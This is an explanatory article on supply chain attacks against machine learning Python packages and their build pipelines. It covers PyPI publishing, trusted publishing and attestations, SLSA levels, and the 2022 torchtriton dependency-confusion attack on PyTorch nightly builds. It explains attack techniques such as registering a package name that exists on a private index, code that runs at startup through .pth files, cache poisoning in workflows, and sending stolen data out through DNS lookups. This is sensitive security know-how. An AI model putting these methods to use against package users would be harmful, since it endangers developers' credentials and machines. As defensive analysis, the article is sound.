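# Compromise of machine learning framework packages and build pipelines

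## How machine learning software reaches its users

Compromising machine learning packages and build pipelines is a form of software supply chain attack. An attacker puts hostile code into a library that developers already use, or into the automated system that builds it, and developers then install that code with their usual command. Attackers reached users this way in 2022 through PyTorch, a framework for building and training neural networks; in 2024 through Ultralytics, a library for recognising objects in images; and twice in 2026 through LiteLLM, which gives programs one interface to many providers' models.

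Most machine learning software is written for Python and distributed as packages, which are bundles of software that an installer such as pip downloads and installs. Installers fetch packages from a package index, a server that stores them by name and version. The public default for Python is the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can open an account and publish under a name that nobody has taken. PyTorch's page on PyPI carries the index's standard warning that PyPI is "a repository for distributing packages, not a service for auditing them".

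### From a commit to an upload

PyTorch 2.15, for example, was released on 28 October 2026 with 3,117 commits (recorded changes to the source code) from 583 contributors since the previous version (PyTorch, 2026). The code is in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can propose a change through a pull request. A hostile change could get past the reviewers. It could also do harm before they decide, because the project automatically runs proposed code to test it.

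Those tests are part of the project's pipeline, the automated steps that test, build and publish its software. On GitHub, a file in the repository, called a workflow, lists which steps run on which events, such as a new pull request or a set time each night. The machine that runs a workflow is called a runner. GitHub supplies runners that start clean for each job. A self-hosted runner belongs to the project and may keep files or running programs from one job to the next.

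About a month before a release, PyTorch's engineers cut a release branch, a copy of the code that afterwards receives little except fixes. PyTorch's release instructions give 28 September as the date for version 2.15. Someone with the necessary permissions then pushes a tag, which labels one exact state of the code and starts the workflows that build the release for each combination of operating system, processor, Python version and GPU platform.

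PyTorch's build output depends on more than PyTorch's own source. The build workflows use shared steps that the project keeps in a second repository, and they install compilers and other build tools. At least a week before cutting the release branch, the engineers must also choose which version of Triton, a compiler for GPU code, goes with the release. An outsider who controls any of these can get code into the finished files without changing the source in the main repository, so reviewing that source would not reveal it.

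A wheel is a package of prebuilt files ready to install, while a source distribution contains the source code from which an installer can build them. PyTorch's PyPI page lists 28 wheels and no source distribution for version 2.15.0. Installing a wheel saves users from building the library themselves, which takes 30 to 60 minutes the first time and requires at least 10 GB of free disk space. However, most of the wheel's bulk is compiled machine code, which users cannot simply open and read.

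Release candidates first go to a test area of download.pytorch.org, PyTorch's own package index, where engineers check them for faults, speed and size. Scripts then copy the approved wheels to the stable area of that index and afterwards to PyPI. Each version can be copied to PyPI only once, so the instructions include a warning to be careful. Running the scripts for version 2.6 required access to PyTorch's Amazon Web Services account and its PyPI projects. An outsider with the same access could skip the pipeline and publish files built anywhere.

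Publishing to PyPI has traditionally relied on a token, a stored secret that lets its holder upload releases. A newer method, trusted publishing, needs no stored secret, and attestations are signed statements that tie a file to whoever built or published it. PyTorch used neither for version 2.15.0. The release's PyPI page shows that it was uploaded with twine, the usual command-line tool, and lists no provenance (the record of which source, workflow and machine produced a file) for any of its 28 wheels. If someone stole PyTorch's token and uploaded a version 2.15.1, its page would look the same in this respect as the page for the genuine 2.15.0.

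### From the index to three machines

When a user runs `pip install torch`, pip fetches the list of available versions, normally chooses the newest stable one, picks the wheel whose filename matches the machine, and unpacks it. It does the same for every dependency (a package that another package needs), and then for the dependencies of those. An attacker has to influence only one of these choices, for example through a mistyped package name, an unexpected index, or a malicious new version of a small package far down the list.

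A build server reinstalls packages every time its workflow runs, often starting from an empty machine. Unless the project has fixed its package versions, the server may install a new release within minutes of its upload, when nobody is watching. A training cluster usually gets its software from a container image, which is a frozen copy of a complete software environment. Engineers install the packages into the image once and start it on every machine in the cluster, so one bad installation on the build server can be copied to hundreds of machines.

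### What machine learning adds

The path described so far is much the same for any Python library, but it suits machine learning libraries less well because they need GPUs. The tags in a wheel's filename can specify the Python version, the binary interface and the platform, but not the GPU software that the wheel requires. *PEP 817* (Dekhtiar, Górny and colleagues, 2025), a proposal to change the wheel format, describes the workarounds that projects have adopted and points out the security risk in several of them.

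PyTorch's workaround is to run separate indexes. For the final test build of version 2.13, PyTorch (2026) listed seven index addresses: one for machines without a GPU, three for versions of CUDA (NVIDIA's GPU software), two for ROCm (AMD's equivalent) and one for Intel GPUs. The user must put the right address into the install command. When an installer draws on two indexes, the same package name can exist on both, and the way pip chooses between them made the 2022 attack on PyTorch possible. According to Dekhtiar and colleagues, this problem has forced PyTorch's team to keep a mirror of all of PyTorch's dependencies. As a crude measure of the trouble the arrangement causes, they report that in December 2025, 552 of the 8,136 issues on the tracker of uv, another installer, contained the word "torch".

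Other projects put the hardware in the package name. XGBoost, a library for decision-tree models, publishes `xgboost` for NVIDIA GPUs and `xgboost-cpu` for machines without one. Users come to expect such endings, so a stranger could register `numpy-cuda` and pass it off as a GPU version of NumPy, the standard numerical library. CuPy, which runs NumPy-style computations on GPUs, has registered 55 names beginning with "cupy" and has never used most of them. Dekhtiar and colleagues see the list as a sign of how much effort it takes to keep squatters away.

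FlashAttention, a library that speeds up a central step in language models, publishes only a source distribution on PyPI, with no wheels. Its build script detects the machine's hardware and software, then downloads a suitable wheel from a different server. Because pip does not control this second download, the wheel's provenance cannot be properly tracked. Users must also allow the package to run arbitrary code during installation.

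Some projects also publish outside PyPI because their files are too large. PyPI's *Storage Limits* page gives default limits of 100 MB per file and 10 GB per project. PyTorch 2.15.0 alone takes up 9.0 GB, and each of its wheels for Linux on ordinary Intel and AMD processors is about 539 MB, so PyTorch can publish on PyPI only because PyPI has raised the project's limits. PyPI generally refuses such increases to projects that publish nightly builds, which a pipeline makes from the newest code for early testing. This helps explain why projects tend to host nightly builds on their own indexes, where users again have to combine two sources.

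*PEP 817* proposes letting a single package name carry several GPU builds and having the installer pick one. A first part of the plan, covering the file format, was provisionally accepted in October 2026. The plan requires a program to detect the GPU. Dekhtiar and colleagues acknowledge that if installers ran whatever detection program a wheel named, anyone who published a wheel could run code on machines where the installer had only checked whether to install it. They rule that out, but how a detection program should become trusted enough to run without the user's approval remains the most contested part of their design.

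Testing GPU code requires GPUs, and compiling it for many GPU models requires large machines. Both cost much more than an ordinary runner, so many projects connect their own machines, called self-hosted runners. IREE, a compiler for machine learning models, builds its Linux packages on isolated self-hosted runners that it uses only for code already checked in. This restriction matters because a self-hosted runner that also tests pull requests from strangers runs their code on the project's own hardware, and that code may still be there when the next job begins.

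Finally, machine learning software often has many dependencies. PyTorch needs Triton and, for its GPU builds on Linux, a set of NVIDIA libraries. Applications built on PyTorch add packages for loading data, fetching models and calling commercial model providers. The developer chooses a few of these packages, and the installer selects and installs the rest.

### When a package's code runs

Downloading a hostile package does no harm until some of its code runs, and there are three moments at which that can happen.

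Whether a package can run its own code during installation depends on its form. A wheel is a zip archive that the installer only unpacks, so none of the project's code runs. A source distribution has to be built first, and its build script can do anything the user can do. Many users therefore switch off source distributions, although they then lose packages such as FlashAttention.

The next step is import, when a program loads the package. According to Python's notes on version 3.15, Python finds the file, reads it, compiles it and executes all its top-level code, meaning every statement outside a function. Malicious code there runs even if the program never calls anything from the package. Version 3.15 also lets programmers mark an import as "lazy", which delays loading until the program first uses the package, so the code never runs if the program doesn't use it.

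Code can also run every time Python starts, whatever the program. *PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026) explains that before the user's program starts, a standard module named `site` looks in the folder of installed packages for files ending in `.pth`. These files are meant to add folders to the list in which Python searches for modules. But if a line in one of them begins with the word `import`, Python executes the whole line, which can hold an entire program because semicolons can join statements. According to older Python documentation, the interpreter then tries to import a module named `sitecustomize` and continues silently if none exists.

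A wheel can include either kind of file, so its safety at installation lasts only until the next Python process starts, which on a build server may be the next step of the workflow. Nobody has to import the package for the code to run, as Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* stresses. Even using pip to list the packages in an infected environment can set the code off, because pip is itself a Python program. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the theft of credentials through startup hooks of this sort.

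Python's developers could not simply stop `.pth` files from running code, because legitimate packages rely on it. Coverage.py, which measures how much of a program its tests exercise, uses a `.pth` file to start measuring before a subprocess runs its first line, as its developer explained in the discussion of *PEP 829*. Python 3.15 instead introduces a second kind of file, ending in `.start`, which can only name a function inside a module for Python to call. Auditors can inspect a named function more easily than a line of code in a `.pth` file, and they can find the new files by their extension.

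Support for `import` lines in `.pth` files will take years to disappear. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code*, Python versions 3.15 to 3.17 still execute these lines unless a matching `.start` file exists, and versions from 3.18 on ignore them. Attackers will lose little when support ends, since a hostile package can include a `.start` file as easily as a `.pth` file. Warsaw concedes this, and in its *PEP 829* decision the Python Steering Council asked for text acknowledging that the changes "do not materially alter the broader threat model".

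### What the code finds there

Python does not isolate packages from the account of the person who installed them, so package code can read whatever that account can read. NHIMG, a trade site on machine credentials, reports that startup code can reach cloud profiles, cached tokens, developers' configuration files and SSH keys, which are used to log in to other machines. People who work on machine learning tend to have many of these. A laptop may hold a key for a commercial model provider, which a thief can use to run up charges on the owner's account, and a token for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. If the token has write access, the thief can replace the owner's published models.

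Training clusters are more valuable targets because their jobs need credentials for the cloud storage that holds training data and saved models, and because GPU time is itself worth stealing. A build server may hold the token used to publish another package, and malicious code that steals this token can spread to that package's users.

### Routes of attack

Hostile code can reach these machines by four routes, each of which can involve either the package the user asked for or one of its dependencies.

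| Route | What the attacker does | What stays genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong index | Publishes a public package under a name that a project uses on another index, so that the installer takes the public one (dependency confusion) | The project's source, pipeline and credentials |
| Poisoned build | Gets code into the pipeline, which builds it into an official release | The publisher's identity, and often the source in the repository |
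| Stolen credential | Uploads a release of their own with the project's publishing token | The source and the pipeline |
| Lookalike name | Registers a name that suggests a well-known package, sometimes by a misspelling (typosquatting) | Everything about the real package |

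## What trusted publishing and signed attestations are designed to prove

Trusted publishing and signed attestations both rely on a third party, usually GitHub, to confirm which workflow is running, rather than on a secret that the project keeps. The guarantee is strong if every part works, but several parts depend on the projects and the people who install their packages.

### Trusted publishing, step by step

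PyPI (2023) launched trusted publishing in April 2023 for GitHub Actions, the service that runs GitHub workflows. It now also accepts GitLab, Google Cloud and ActiveState. The method uses OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service prove to another who is making a request. The proof is an identity token, a signed message containing claims about the requester, such as the name of its repository. PyPI checks the signature with the issuer's public key. An attacker therefore cannot forge a token even if they know which claims it should contain, according to *Trusted publishing* (2023), an article by Trail of Bits, the security firm that did much of the development work.

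Suppose an invented organisation, `foglab`, keeps the source of an invented project, `fogtensor`, in its GitHub account. Based on PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details*, a release would run as follows.

1. Before the first release, an owner of the project logs in to PyPI and registers a publisher: account `foglab`, repository `fogtensor`, workflow file `release.yml`, environment `pypi`. An environment is a GitHub setting that can hold a job back until a named person approves it. PyPI also looks up the account's permanent ID number, say 4471002, and stores it.
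2. To publish version 1.4.0, a maintainer pushes a tag, and GitHub starts `release.yml`. One job builds the wheels. A second job, which has permission to request identity tokens, collects the wheels for upload.
3. The second job requests an identity token. GitHub fills in the claims from its own records of the run and signs them.
4. The job sends the token to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the claims with the publishers registered on the index.
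5. If they match, PyPI returns an upload token that works for 15 minutes. The job uses it like any other publishing token.

The comparison in step 4 would treat three runs like this:

| Claim | Registered on PyPI | Release run | Test workflow in the same repository | Stranger who took over the name `foglab` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | `foglab/fogtensor` | `foglab/fogtensor` | `foglab/fogtensor` | `foglab/fogtensor` |
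| Account ID | 4471002 | 4471002 | 4471002 | 9938417 |
| Workflow file | `release.yml` | `release.yml` | `tests.yml` | `release.yml` |
| Environment | `pypi` | `pypi` | none | `pypi` |
| Result | | Upload token | Refusal | Refusal |

The last column shows an account resurrection attack. If `foglab` renames or deletes its account, a stranger can register the freed name and recreate the repository, workflow and environment under it. But the new account has a different ID number, so the comparison fails. PyPI lacks this protection for GitLab because it checks only the name there. In a guide for package indexes, Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, warns that the generic claims in every identity token are not enough for many providers, so an index has to write separate checks for each provider.

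PyPI exchanges the identity token for one of its own tokens, rather than accepting it directly for uploads, because leaked PyPI tokens are easier to detect. They all begin with the same few characters, so GitHub can scan public repositories for them and PyPI can revoke them automatically. Identity tokens look like random text, which makes them hard to find this way.

The upload token's short lifetime protects against theft from a laptop, a log or a settings file, but it does little against malicious code already running inside the publishing job, because 15 minutes is plenty of time to upload a file. The token also works for every project that has registered the same publisher, so one hijacked workflow could release malicious versions of several packages.

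Project owners have to revoke older stored tokens themselves, because registering a publisher does not cancel them. Publishers belong to projects, not people, so when a maintainer leaves, any publisher they registered stays in place until somebody removes it.

### What an attestation contains

Trusted publishing controls who can upload, but it gives users no way to check a file later. PyPI used to accept PGP signatures for that purpose, which developers made with keys they managed themselves. According to *PEP 740* (Woodruff, Tuesca and Ingram, 2024), PyPI stopped accepting these signatures in May 2023, after an investigation found that most could not be linked to a public key or otherwise meaningfully verified. PyPI could not check them at upload because it had no way to find the right key.

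*PEP 740* defines a replacement that includes the material needed to verify it. Each attestation contains a signed statement about one file, a certificate for the key that signed it, and normally an entry from a public log. Projects that use trusted publishing on GitHub rarely have to do anything extra to produce attestations. According to Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024), the official publishing action (a ready-made workflow step) has produced them by default since version 1.11.0.

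PyPI's documentation examines a real attestation for a wheel of the demonstration package `sampleproject`. The attestation's statement contains only the filename, the SHA-256 hash of the file's contents, and a label for the type of attestation. There is no known practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The publisher's identity is in the certificate.

That certificate comes from Sigstore, a public signing service. *Sigstore*, the 2022 paper that proposed the system, describes it as a way to spare developers the work and risk of managing signing keys. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* explains how a release uses it. The publishing job creates a new public and private key pair. It sends the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, with an identity token from GitHub. Fulcio checks the token and returns a certificate that links the public key to the workflow.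 The job signs the statement with the private key, which it can then throw away.

For `sampleproject`, the certificate was valid for ten minutes, from 22:37:07 to 22:47:07 UTC on 6 November 2024. It links the key to the file `release.yml` on the main branch of the repository `pypa/sampleproject`. Rekor, Sigstore's public log of signatures, recorded the signature at 22:37:08. Because of this timestamp, someone who checks the wheel years later can still see that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

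PyPI accepts two types of attestation. A publish attestation shows which trusted publisher uploaded the file, and the attestation's signing identity must match that publisher exactly. An SLSA provenance attestation traces the file to its source. PyPI accepts provenance attestations from any workflow in the registered repository, because projects often build a package in one workflow and publish it from another. Anyone who wants to confirm that a particular workflow built the file must check that separately.

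### What a verifier computes and compares

To check the wheel, a verifier (usually a program) needs the file, its attestation and Sigstore's root certificate, which it must already have from a source that it trusts. It then does the following:

1. It confirms that the signing certificate leads back to Sigstore's root, which shows that Fulcio issued it.
2. It compares the identity in the certificate with the identity that it expects for `sampleproject`.
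3. It uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature on the statement.
4. It computes the wheel's SHA-256 hash and compares the hash and filename with those in the statement.
5. It checks that the log entry is genuine and that its time falls within the certificate's ten minutes.

An attacker who alters the wheel on a mirror fails at step 4, because the hash no longer matches. If they also edit the hash in the statement, the signature fails at step 3. They could sign the new statement with their own key, but Fulcio will only issue them a certificate for an identity they control, which won't match the expected identity at step 2. A verifier with no expected identity to compare against would accept the altered wheel.

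Rekor hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of the results, and continues until a single root hash remains. The attestation for the `sampleproject` entry includes 12 of the intermediate hashes, from a log that then held 25,232,885 entries. In step 5, the verifier hashes the entry, combines that hash with each of the 12 in turn, and compares the result with the root hash that the log has signed. A match confirms that the entry is in the log, without the verifier having to download the other 25 million.

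Sigstore's users have to trust Fulcio, and an attacker with a false certificate from Fulcio would pass the signature check. One public log therefore records Fulcio's certificates, and another, Rekor, records the signatures made with them. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) describes verifiers consulting both. A project that monitors the logs could notice a signature in its name that it never made. This protection works only if someone is monitoring, and the malicious release may already have users by the time they notice.

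PyPI itself runs these checks when a file is uploaded, and *PEP 740* requires it to reject the upload if any attestation is invalid. The proposal does not settle whether projects must provide attestations or whether installers such as pip should check them. It also states that users still have to trust the index, because a dishonest index could replace a file and omit its attestation. A verifier that doesn't require attestations would then accept the replacement.

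### What the SLSA levels add

A publish attestation shows which workflow uploaded a file, but not how the project built it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry specification that grades build provenance by how hard it would be to falsify. SLSA's *Build* summarises the four build levels in the current version, 1.2.

| Level | What the level requires | What it takes to forge the record |
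|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | There is no record |
| Build L1 | A record of how the package was built, which may be unsigned | Almost no effort |
| Build L2 | A hosted build service that generates and signs the record | A deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one |
| Build L3 | A service that also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | A vulnerability that most attackers could not exploit |

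L1 mainly catches mistakes, such as a release built from a commit missing from the public repository. L2 protects the file after the build, since nobody can alter it without invalidating the signed record. L3 is meant to protect the build itself by requiring that no build can change another running at the same time, leave anything behind for a later one, or put false entries into a cache another build uses.

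Even at L3, the project's own build steps may supply the names and hashes of the output files. The build service then attests to the source, settings and isolation of the build, but not to those names and hashes.

The difference between L2 and L3 mattered on 11 May 2026, when attackers published 84 malicious package files under 42 names belonging to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The worm in those files spread to more than 170 packages on npm, the main JavaScript index, including some of the AI company Mistral's. SLSA (2026) describes three steps:

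- A TanStack workflow used a trigger called `pull_request_target`, which runs with the repository's own privileges even when an outsider has proposed the change. The workflow executed the outsider's code.
- That code altered a cache, a store of downloaded files that later runs reuse.
- When the real release workflow restored the cache, the planted code read the run's identity token from the runner's memory and used it to publish.

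The malicious files had valid attestations with the correct repository, workflow and branch. Several reports called these attestations SLSA L3. SLSA's developers disagree. They say that npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2 and that the attack depended on things L3 forbids, including the poisoned cache. The developers have an interest in defending their own levels, but the rule against cache poisoning is in the specification, and a service that enforced it would have blocked this route.

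To reach L3 on GitHub, a project currently has to call a shared workflow instead of writing its own build steps. Users then have to trust whoever controls the shared workflow, rather than each project's developers, to keep the build steps safe.

### The guarantee and its premises

Together, these mechanisms guarantee that a file that passes the checks was made by the project's release workflow from the project's source, provided that no one is misusing the source account, the workflow is sound, the runner is uncompromised, the verifier knows which identity to expect, and GitHub and Sigstore work as documented. The signature checks cannot establish the first three conditions, and the verifier has to supply the expected identity itself.

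An attacker who takes over a maintainer's GitHub account can commit malicious code and push a release tag. The project's real workflow then builds the code, GitHub issues a valid identity token, and Sigstore records a valid signature, so a verifier would find nothing wrong. SLSA's guidance on checking build provenance excludes this case because it assumes an attacker who can start builds and upload to the index but cannot write to the source repository.

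The stolen account does not have to belong to a senior maintainer. PyPI warns that, by default, anyone who can commit directly to the repository can also edit the publishing workflow so that it runs when they choose. A project can reduce this risk by requiring a second person to approve each release and by limiting who may create release tags. SLSA 1.2 has a separate Source Track, which records whether a commit went through the required review. Users who require that record along with the build provenance make a single stolen account less useful to an attacker.

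Relying on GitHub to identify who is running a workflow is another weak point. *Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing* (2024) considers two attacks. In one, a thief logs in with a signer's stolen credentials; in the other, an identity provider issues a claim for someone who never logged in. A verifier that relies on one provider accepts the claim in both cases. The paper proposes requiring a matching claim from a second, independent provider, which would stop these attacks unless the attacker controlled that provider as well.

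The workflow is sound if it runs only code that the maintainers have accepted and keeps everything else away from the identity token. Otherwise, an outsider's code can be released under the project's real identity, as happened to TanStack. GitHub refuses identity tokens to runs that start from an outsider's pull request, except through the dangerous `pull_request_target` trigger. PyPI recommends a publishing job with just two steps, fetching the finished files from a separate build job and uploading them. A compromised build tool then cannot reach the token, but it can still tamper with the files before the publishing job signs them.

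No check on the attestation would have caught the TanStack releases, because the expected workflow produced them. Checking the status of the runs would have worked, since both runs that published malicious files failed after one of the workflow's own tests detected a problem. SLSA's developers estimate that an alarm for releases from failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes, although a more careful attacker could let the run finish normally.

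Even with a careful workflow, malicious software on the runner could replace a compiled library just before the signing step, and the attestation would then contain the correct hash of the malicious file. Self-hosted runners are the most exposed to this, although a restored cache can also bring malicious files onto one of GitHub's clean runners. L3 does not rule out self-hosted runners, since SLSA allows a build to send work to one that the build service does not protect.

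The certificate for `sampleproject` records that the job ran on one of GitHub's own runners, so a verifier could reject signatures from self-hosted ones. But that entry covers only the signing job. If a project compiles on its own GPU server and publishes from a GitHub runner, which PyPI's advice to separate the two jobs allows, the certificate will record only the GitHub runner. A draft SLSA track for build environments would add signed evidence about the build machine, backed by hardware at the track's highest level.

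Independent rebuilding is another way to check the build machine. Someone else builds the package from the same source on a separate system and compares the results. If the package is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces exactly the same file, this comparison would reveal a file that was altered on the original runner.

A verifier that is not given an expected identity will accept a valid signature from anyone. An attacker who controls a project's PyPI account could register their own repository as a publisher and sign malicious releases from there. PyPI would accept the attestations because it checks them against the currently registered publishers. Only a user who already knew the project's real repository would notice the change.

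The expected identity can come from the project or from the source itself, as in Go, where a package's name is the address of its repository. Otherwise, the verifier can trust the first identity it sees and raise an alarm when a later release has a different one. This gives no protection if the first release was already malicious, and it produces many false alarms. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, replayed such rules on release histories from several package indexes. Comparing the full signing identity raised an alarm for 75.8% of packages with at least two Sigstore-signed releases, largely because the certificate includes the branch or tag, and a version tag changes with every release. A verifier can ignore the branch or tag, but it may then miss a release that an attacker started from an unusual branch.

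pnpm, an installer for JavaScript packages, offers a simpler rule that does not look at the identity. It refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one had, for example one with no attestation when earlier releases had them. Santos-Grueiro tried this on the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages. The latest versions of 16 could not be installed, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. In reconstructed attacks the rule flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of them through by adding evidence of their own.

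### Where a file came from and whether it is safe

According to PyPI's documentation, an attestation shows "where a PyPI package came from, but not whether you should trust it". A valid signature proves that whoever signed the file had access to the named identity at the time, but it doesn't show what the code does. A stranger could publish `fogtensor-cuda` from their own repository, with a legitimate workflow, a clean runner and L3 provenance. The attestation would correctly show that the package came from them, but the package could still steal every credential on the machine.

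SLSA's specification does not cover producers who intend harm or the quality of the code. A package's SLSA level does not apply to its dependencies, so a user who checks `fogtensor` correctly may still install a malicious release of a package it needs, unless they check that one too. Malicious files can also have valid attestations from the project's own pipeline, as TanStack's did in May 2026.

Knowing where a file came from is still useful after an attack. In the Ultralytics case, PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* used attestations and Sigstore's logs to distinguish the malicious releases published through the project's workflow from those the attacker uploaded with an old token.

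## The torchtriton attack on PyTorch nightly builds

Between 25 and 30 December 2022, people who installed a nightly build of PyTorch on Linux with pip also installed a program that could steal their files and SSH keys. The nightly builds depended on `torchtriton`, a build of the Triton compiler that PyTorch served from its own index. Nobody owned that name on PyPI, so the attacker registered it there, and pip installed the attacker's package instead of PyTorch's. The attacker had not compromised PyTorch's source, pipeline or credentials.

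### A known weakness

This technique, dependency confusion, had been public knowledge for almost two years. Bram.us' *Dependency Confusion* (2021) recounts how the security researcher Alex Birsan noticed that a public PayPal project listed internal PayPal packages as dependencies that were missing from npm. He uploaded test packages with the same names to npm to see which copy an installer would choose. Sonatype's *Dependency Hijacking Attack Hits Over 35 Tech Companies* reports that systems at more than 35 technology companies, including Microsoft, Uber and Tesla, fetched his packages automatically. He earned over $130,000 in rewards for reporting the problem. Willison (2021), in *10th February 2021*, warned Python developers that pip's `--extra-index-url` option exposed them to the same attack.

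pip's developers had been arguing about the option since February 2018, as adamcysec, in *PyTorch Dependency Confusion Attack*, points out. Some considered its behaviour a security flaw and others the intended design, and the maintainers said that volunteers could not easily make such a large change. The behaviour even has its own entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, CVE-2018-20225, with a severity score of 7.8 out of 10. Brabban, in *How to get pwned with --extra-index-url*, confirmed that the attack still works and reports that the maintainers have refused to change the behaviour.

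Birsan had to find out the names of private packages, but PyTorch's index was public, so an attacker only had to read the names on it and check which were unregistered on PyPI.

### How pip chose the wrong package

The installation command for nightly builds included `--extra-index-url` and the address of PyTorch's nightly index. This option adds an index to PyPI without giving either of them priority. Stufft (2023), in *PEP 708*, describes what pip then does for each package:

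1. It lists the files available under that name on all the indexes.
2. If the user has supplied hashes, it drops every file that does not match them.
3. It drops files made for other platforms or Python versions.
4. From the rest it picks the best match for the requirements, regardless of which index the file came from. This is normally the highest version.

Pip installed the malicious torchtriton package from PyPI because the attacker had given it a higher version number than PyTorch's own package. PyTorch's notice about the attack said that "the PyPI index takes precedence", and several news reports repeated this, but it is not quite right. Pip's documentation says that there is "no priority in the locations that are searched".

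Suppose PyTorch's index offers `torchtriton` 2.0.0, a number chosen for illustration, and PyPI offers 3.0.0, the version LinuxSecurity gives for the malicious package. Both files are compatible with the machine, and either version satisfies `torch`'s dependency requirement.

| Situation | Candidates | What pip installs |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's index added with `--extra-index-url`, name still free on PyPI | 2.0.0 from PyTorch | 2.0.0 from PyTorch |
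| Same command, after the attacker registers the name | 2.0.0 from PyTorch, 3.0.0 from PyPI | 3.0.0 from PyPI |
| Same command, but PyTorch had already put an empty package on PyPI | 2.0.0 from PyTorch, 0.0.1 from PyPI | 2.0.0 from PyTorch |
| PyTorch's index given with `--index-url`, which replaces PyPI | 2.0.0 from PyTorch | 2.0.0 from PyTorch |

The user's command is the same in the first two rows. Someone who had installed nightly builds safely for months could run that command again on 26 December and get the malicious package.

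Protect AI, a security company, suggests requesting one exact version, which would exclude 3.0.0 in this example. But the attacker can see PyTorch's version numbers and could publish their own package as version 2.0.0.

pip cannot simply refuse every name that appears on two indexes. Stufft traces the problem to the lack of a shared namespace: each index hands out names independently, and installers treat the same name on two indexes as the same project. Often it is. A company may mirror part of PyPI, for example, and Piwheels supplies extra builds of PyPI projects for a particular platform. PyTorch itself publishes `torch` on PyPI and on its own indexes.

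### What the program took

The fake package was almost identical to the real one, according to Aqua Security's *PyTorch Machine Learning Framework Compromised with Malicious Dependency*. The main difference was that it ran an added Linux program, also named `triton`. Developers who used the package normally would have had little reason to suspect anything.

The program started only when some code imported Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default, so installing the nightly build alone did not start it. In *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user asked whether a plain `import torch` would have started the program, and the reply quoted the notice's statement that starting it required explicit code.

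Once running, the program collected the machine's hostname, the username, the working directory, the addresses of its DNS servers and all environment variables, according to PyTorch. Environment variables are settings held in memory, and developers often use them for cloud credentials. The program also read the user's Git configuration, the files in the SSH folder, two system files and the first 1,000 files in the home directory. It could upload only files smaller than 99,999 bytes, but private SSH keys are far smaller. Dark Reading reported in *Cyberattackers Torch Python Machine Learning Project* that the program also took password hashes. This seems to be a misunderstanding of `/etc/passwd`, one of the two system files. The file lists a machine's users but contains no passwords or hashes, as Ducklin explains in *PyTorch*.

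The program sent the stolen data out through DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. The owner of a domain chooses the server that answers lookups for names under it, so an attacker who owns a domain can receive data hidden in the names being looked up. Ducklin, of the security company Sophos, found that the program compressed and encrypted the data, encoded it as letters and digits, and split it into pieces short enough to fit in such names. Some networks that strictly filter web traffic and file transfers do not filter DNS lookups.

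Each lookup can carry very little data. Many networks limit a DNS packet to 512 bytes, so sending 1,000 files just under the program's file-size limit would take at least 195,000 lookups without compression. Ducklin suspects that the program limited the number and size of the files because too many lookups might attract attention.

The encryption key was written into the program, so anyone who had recorded the lookups along the way could extract the key and read the stolen files.

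### Who installed it

The attack reached only people who installed the Linux nightly builds through pip. PyTorch's stable releases did not use `torchtriton`.

Download counts for `torchtriton` differ. SC Media's *Popular machine learning framework PyTorch compromised with malicious dependency* gives more than 2,300, and a comment quoted by ReversingLabs gives around 2,500. Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* gives over 3,000, equal to roughly 0.2% of the about 1.5 million `torch` downloads in the same period.

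None of these figures measures the number of victims. A build server may download the same package many times, and many people who installed it probably never imported Triton. Wiz explains that the program ran only on import, so its claim in the same article that everyone who downloaded the nightly build in those days infected their machine is too strong. But a single download could end up in a container image that ran on many machines.

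Those who ran the malicious code were likely to be valuable targets. Ducklin notes that nightly users include developers of PyTorch and of applications built on it, who may hold keys to their companies' build and production servers. Many were also trying the new compiler planned for PyTorch 2.0, which uses Triton, so they were more likely than most to import Triton.

### PyTorch's response

PyTorch learned of the malicious package at around 16:40 GMT on Friday 30 December. Its developers replaced `torchtriton` in the nightly builds' dependencies with `pytorch-triton`, the same compiler under a new name. A forum user found the change in the repository with a timestamp of 22:49 GMT, about six hours after the discovery. To stop anyone from repeating the attack, the developers also registered the new name on PyPI with an empty placeholder, version 0.0.1. They took down the nightly packages that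 still required `torchtriton`, and asked PyPI to delete the malicious version and transfer the `torchtriton` name to them.

It is unclear exactly when the malicious package stopped being available. Ducklin writes that an empty package had replaced it by 08:38 UTC on 30 December, eight hours before PyTorch says it heard of the problem. Either one of these times is wrong or somebody outside PyTorch replaced the package.

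PyTorch told users to uninstall the nightly packages and clear pip's cache, because pip could otherwise have reinstalled the malicious file from it. These steps removed the program, but the attacker could still use stolen keys, so Ducklin advised users to create new SSH keys even if they found no clear sign of infection, and Wiz recommended revoking any secrets stored on the machines.

### The uploader's claim to be a researcher

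The uploader said the attack was security research. The package's PyPI page stated that it was not the real `torchtriton` and gave the address of the real one, according to Security Affairs' *PyTorch compromised to demonstrate dependency confusion attack on Python environments*. A notice on the domain that received the data said that the script sent "metadata about the host", such as its hostname and working directory, and that this metadata would be deleted once the uploader had reported the problem to the companies concerned.

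In a statement on 1 January, quoted by SC Media, the uploader apologised and said they had deleted everything. They said they had reported the problem on 29 December to Facebook, whose parent company Meta created PyTorch, and had offered to hand over the package. They said they had also sent reports to other companies through HackerOne, a service that handles rewards for reporting vulnerabilities. They argued that a thief would have sold the data instead. They said they had collected more data than usual because the hostname, username and working directory had often not been enough to identify the victim in earlier tests.

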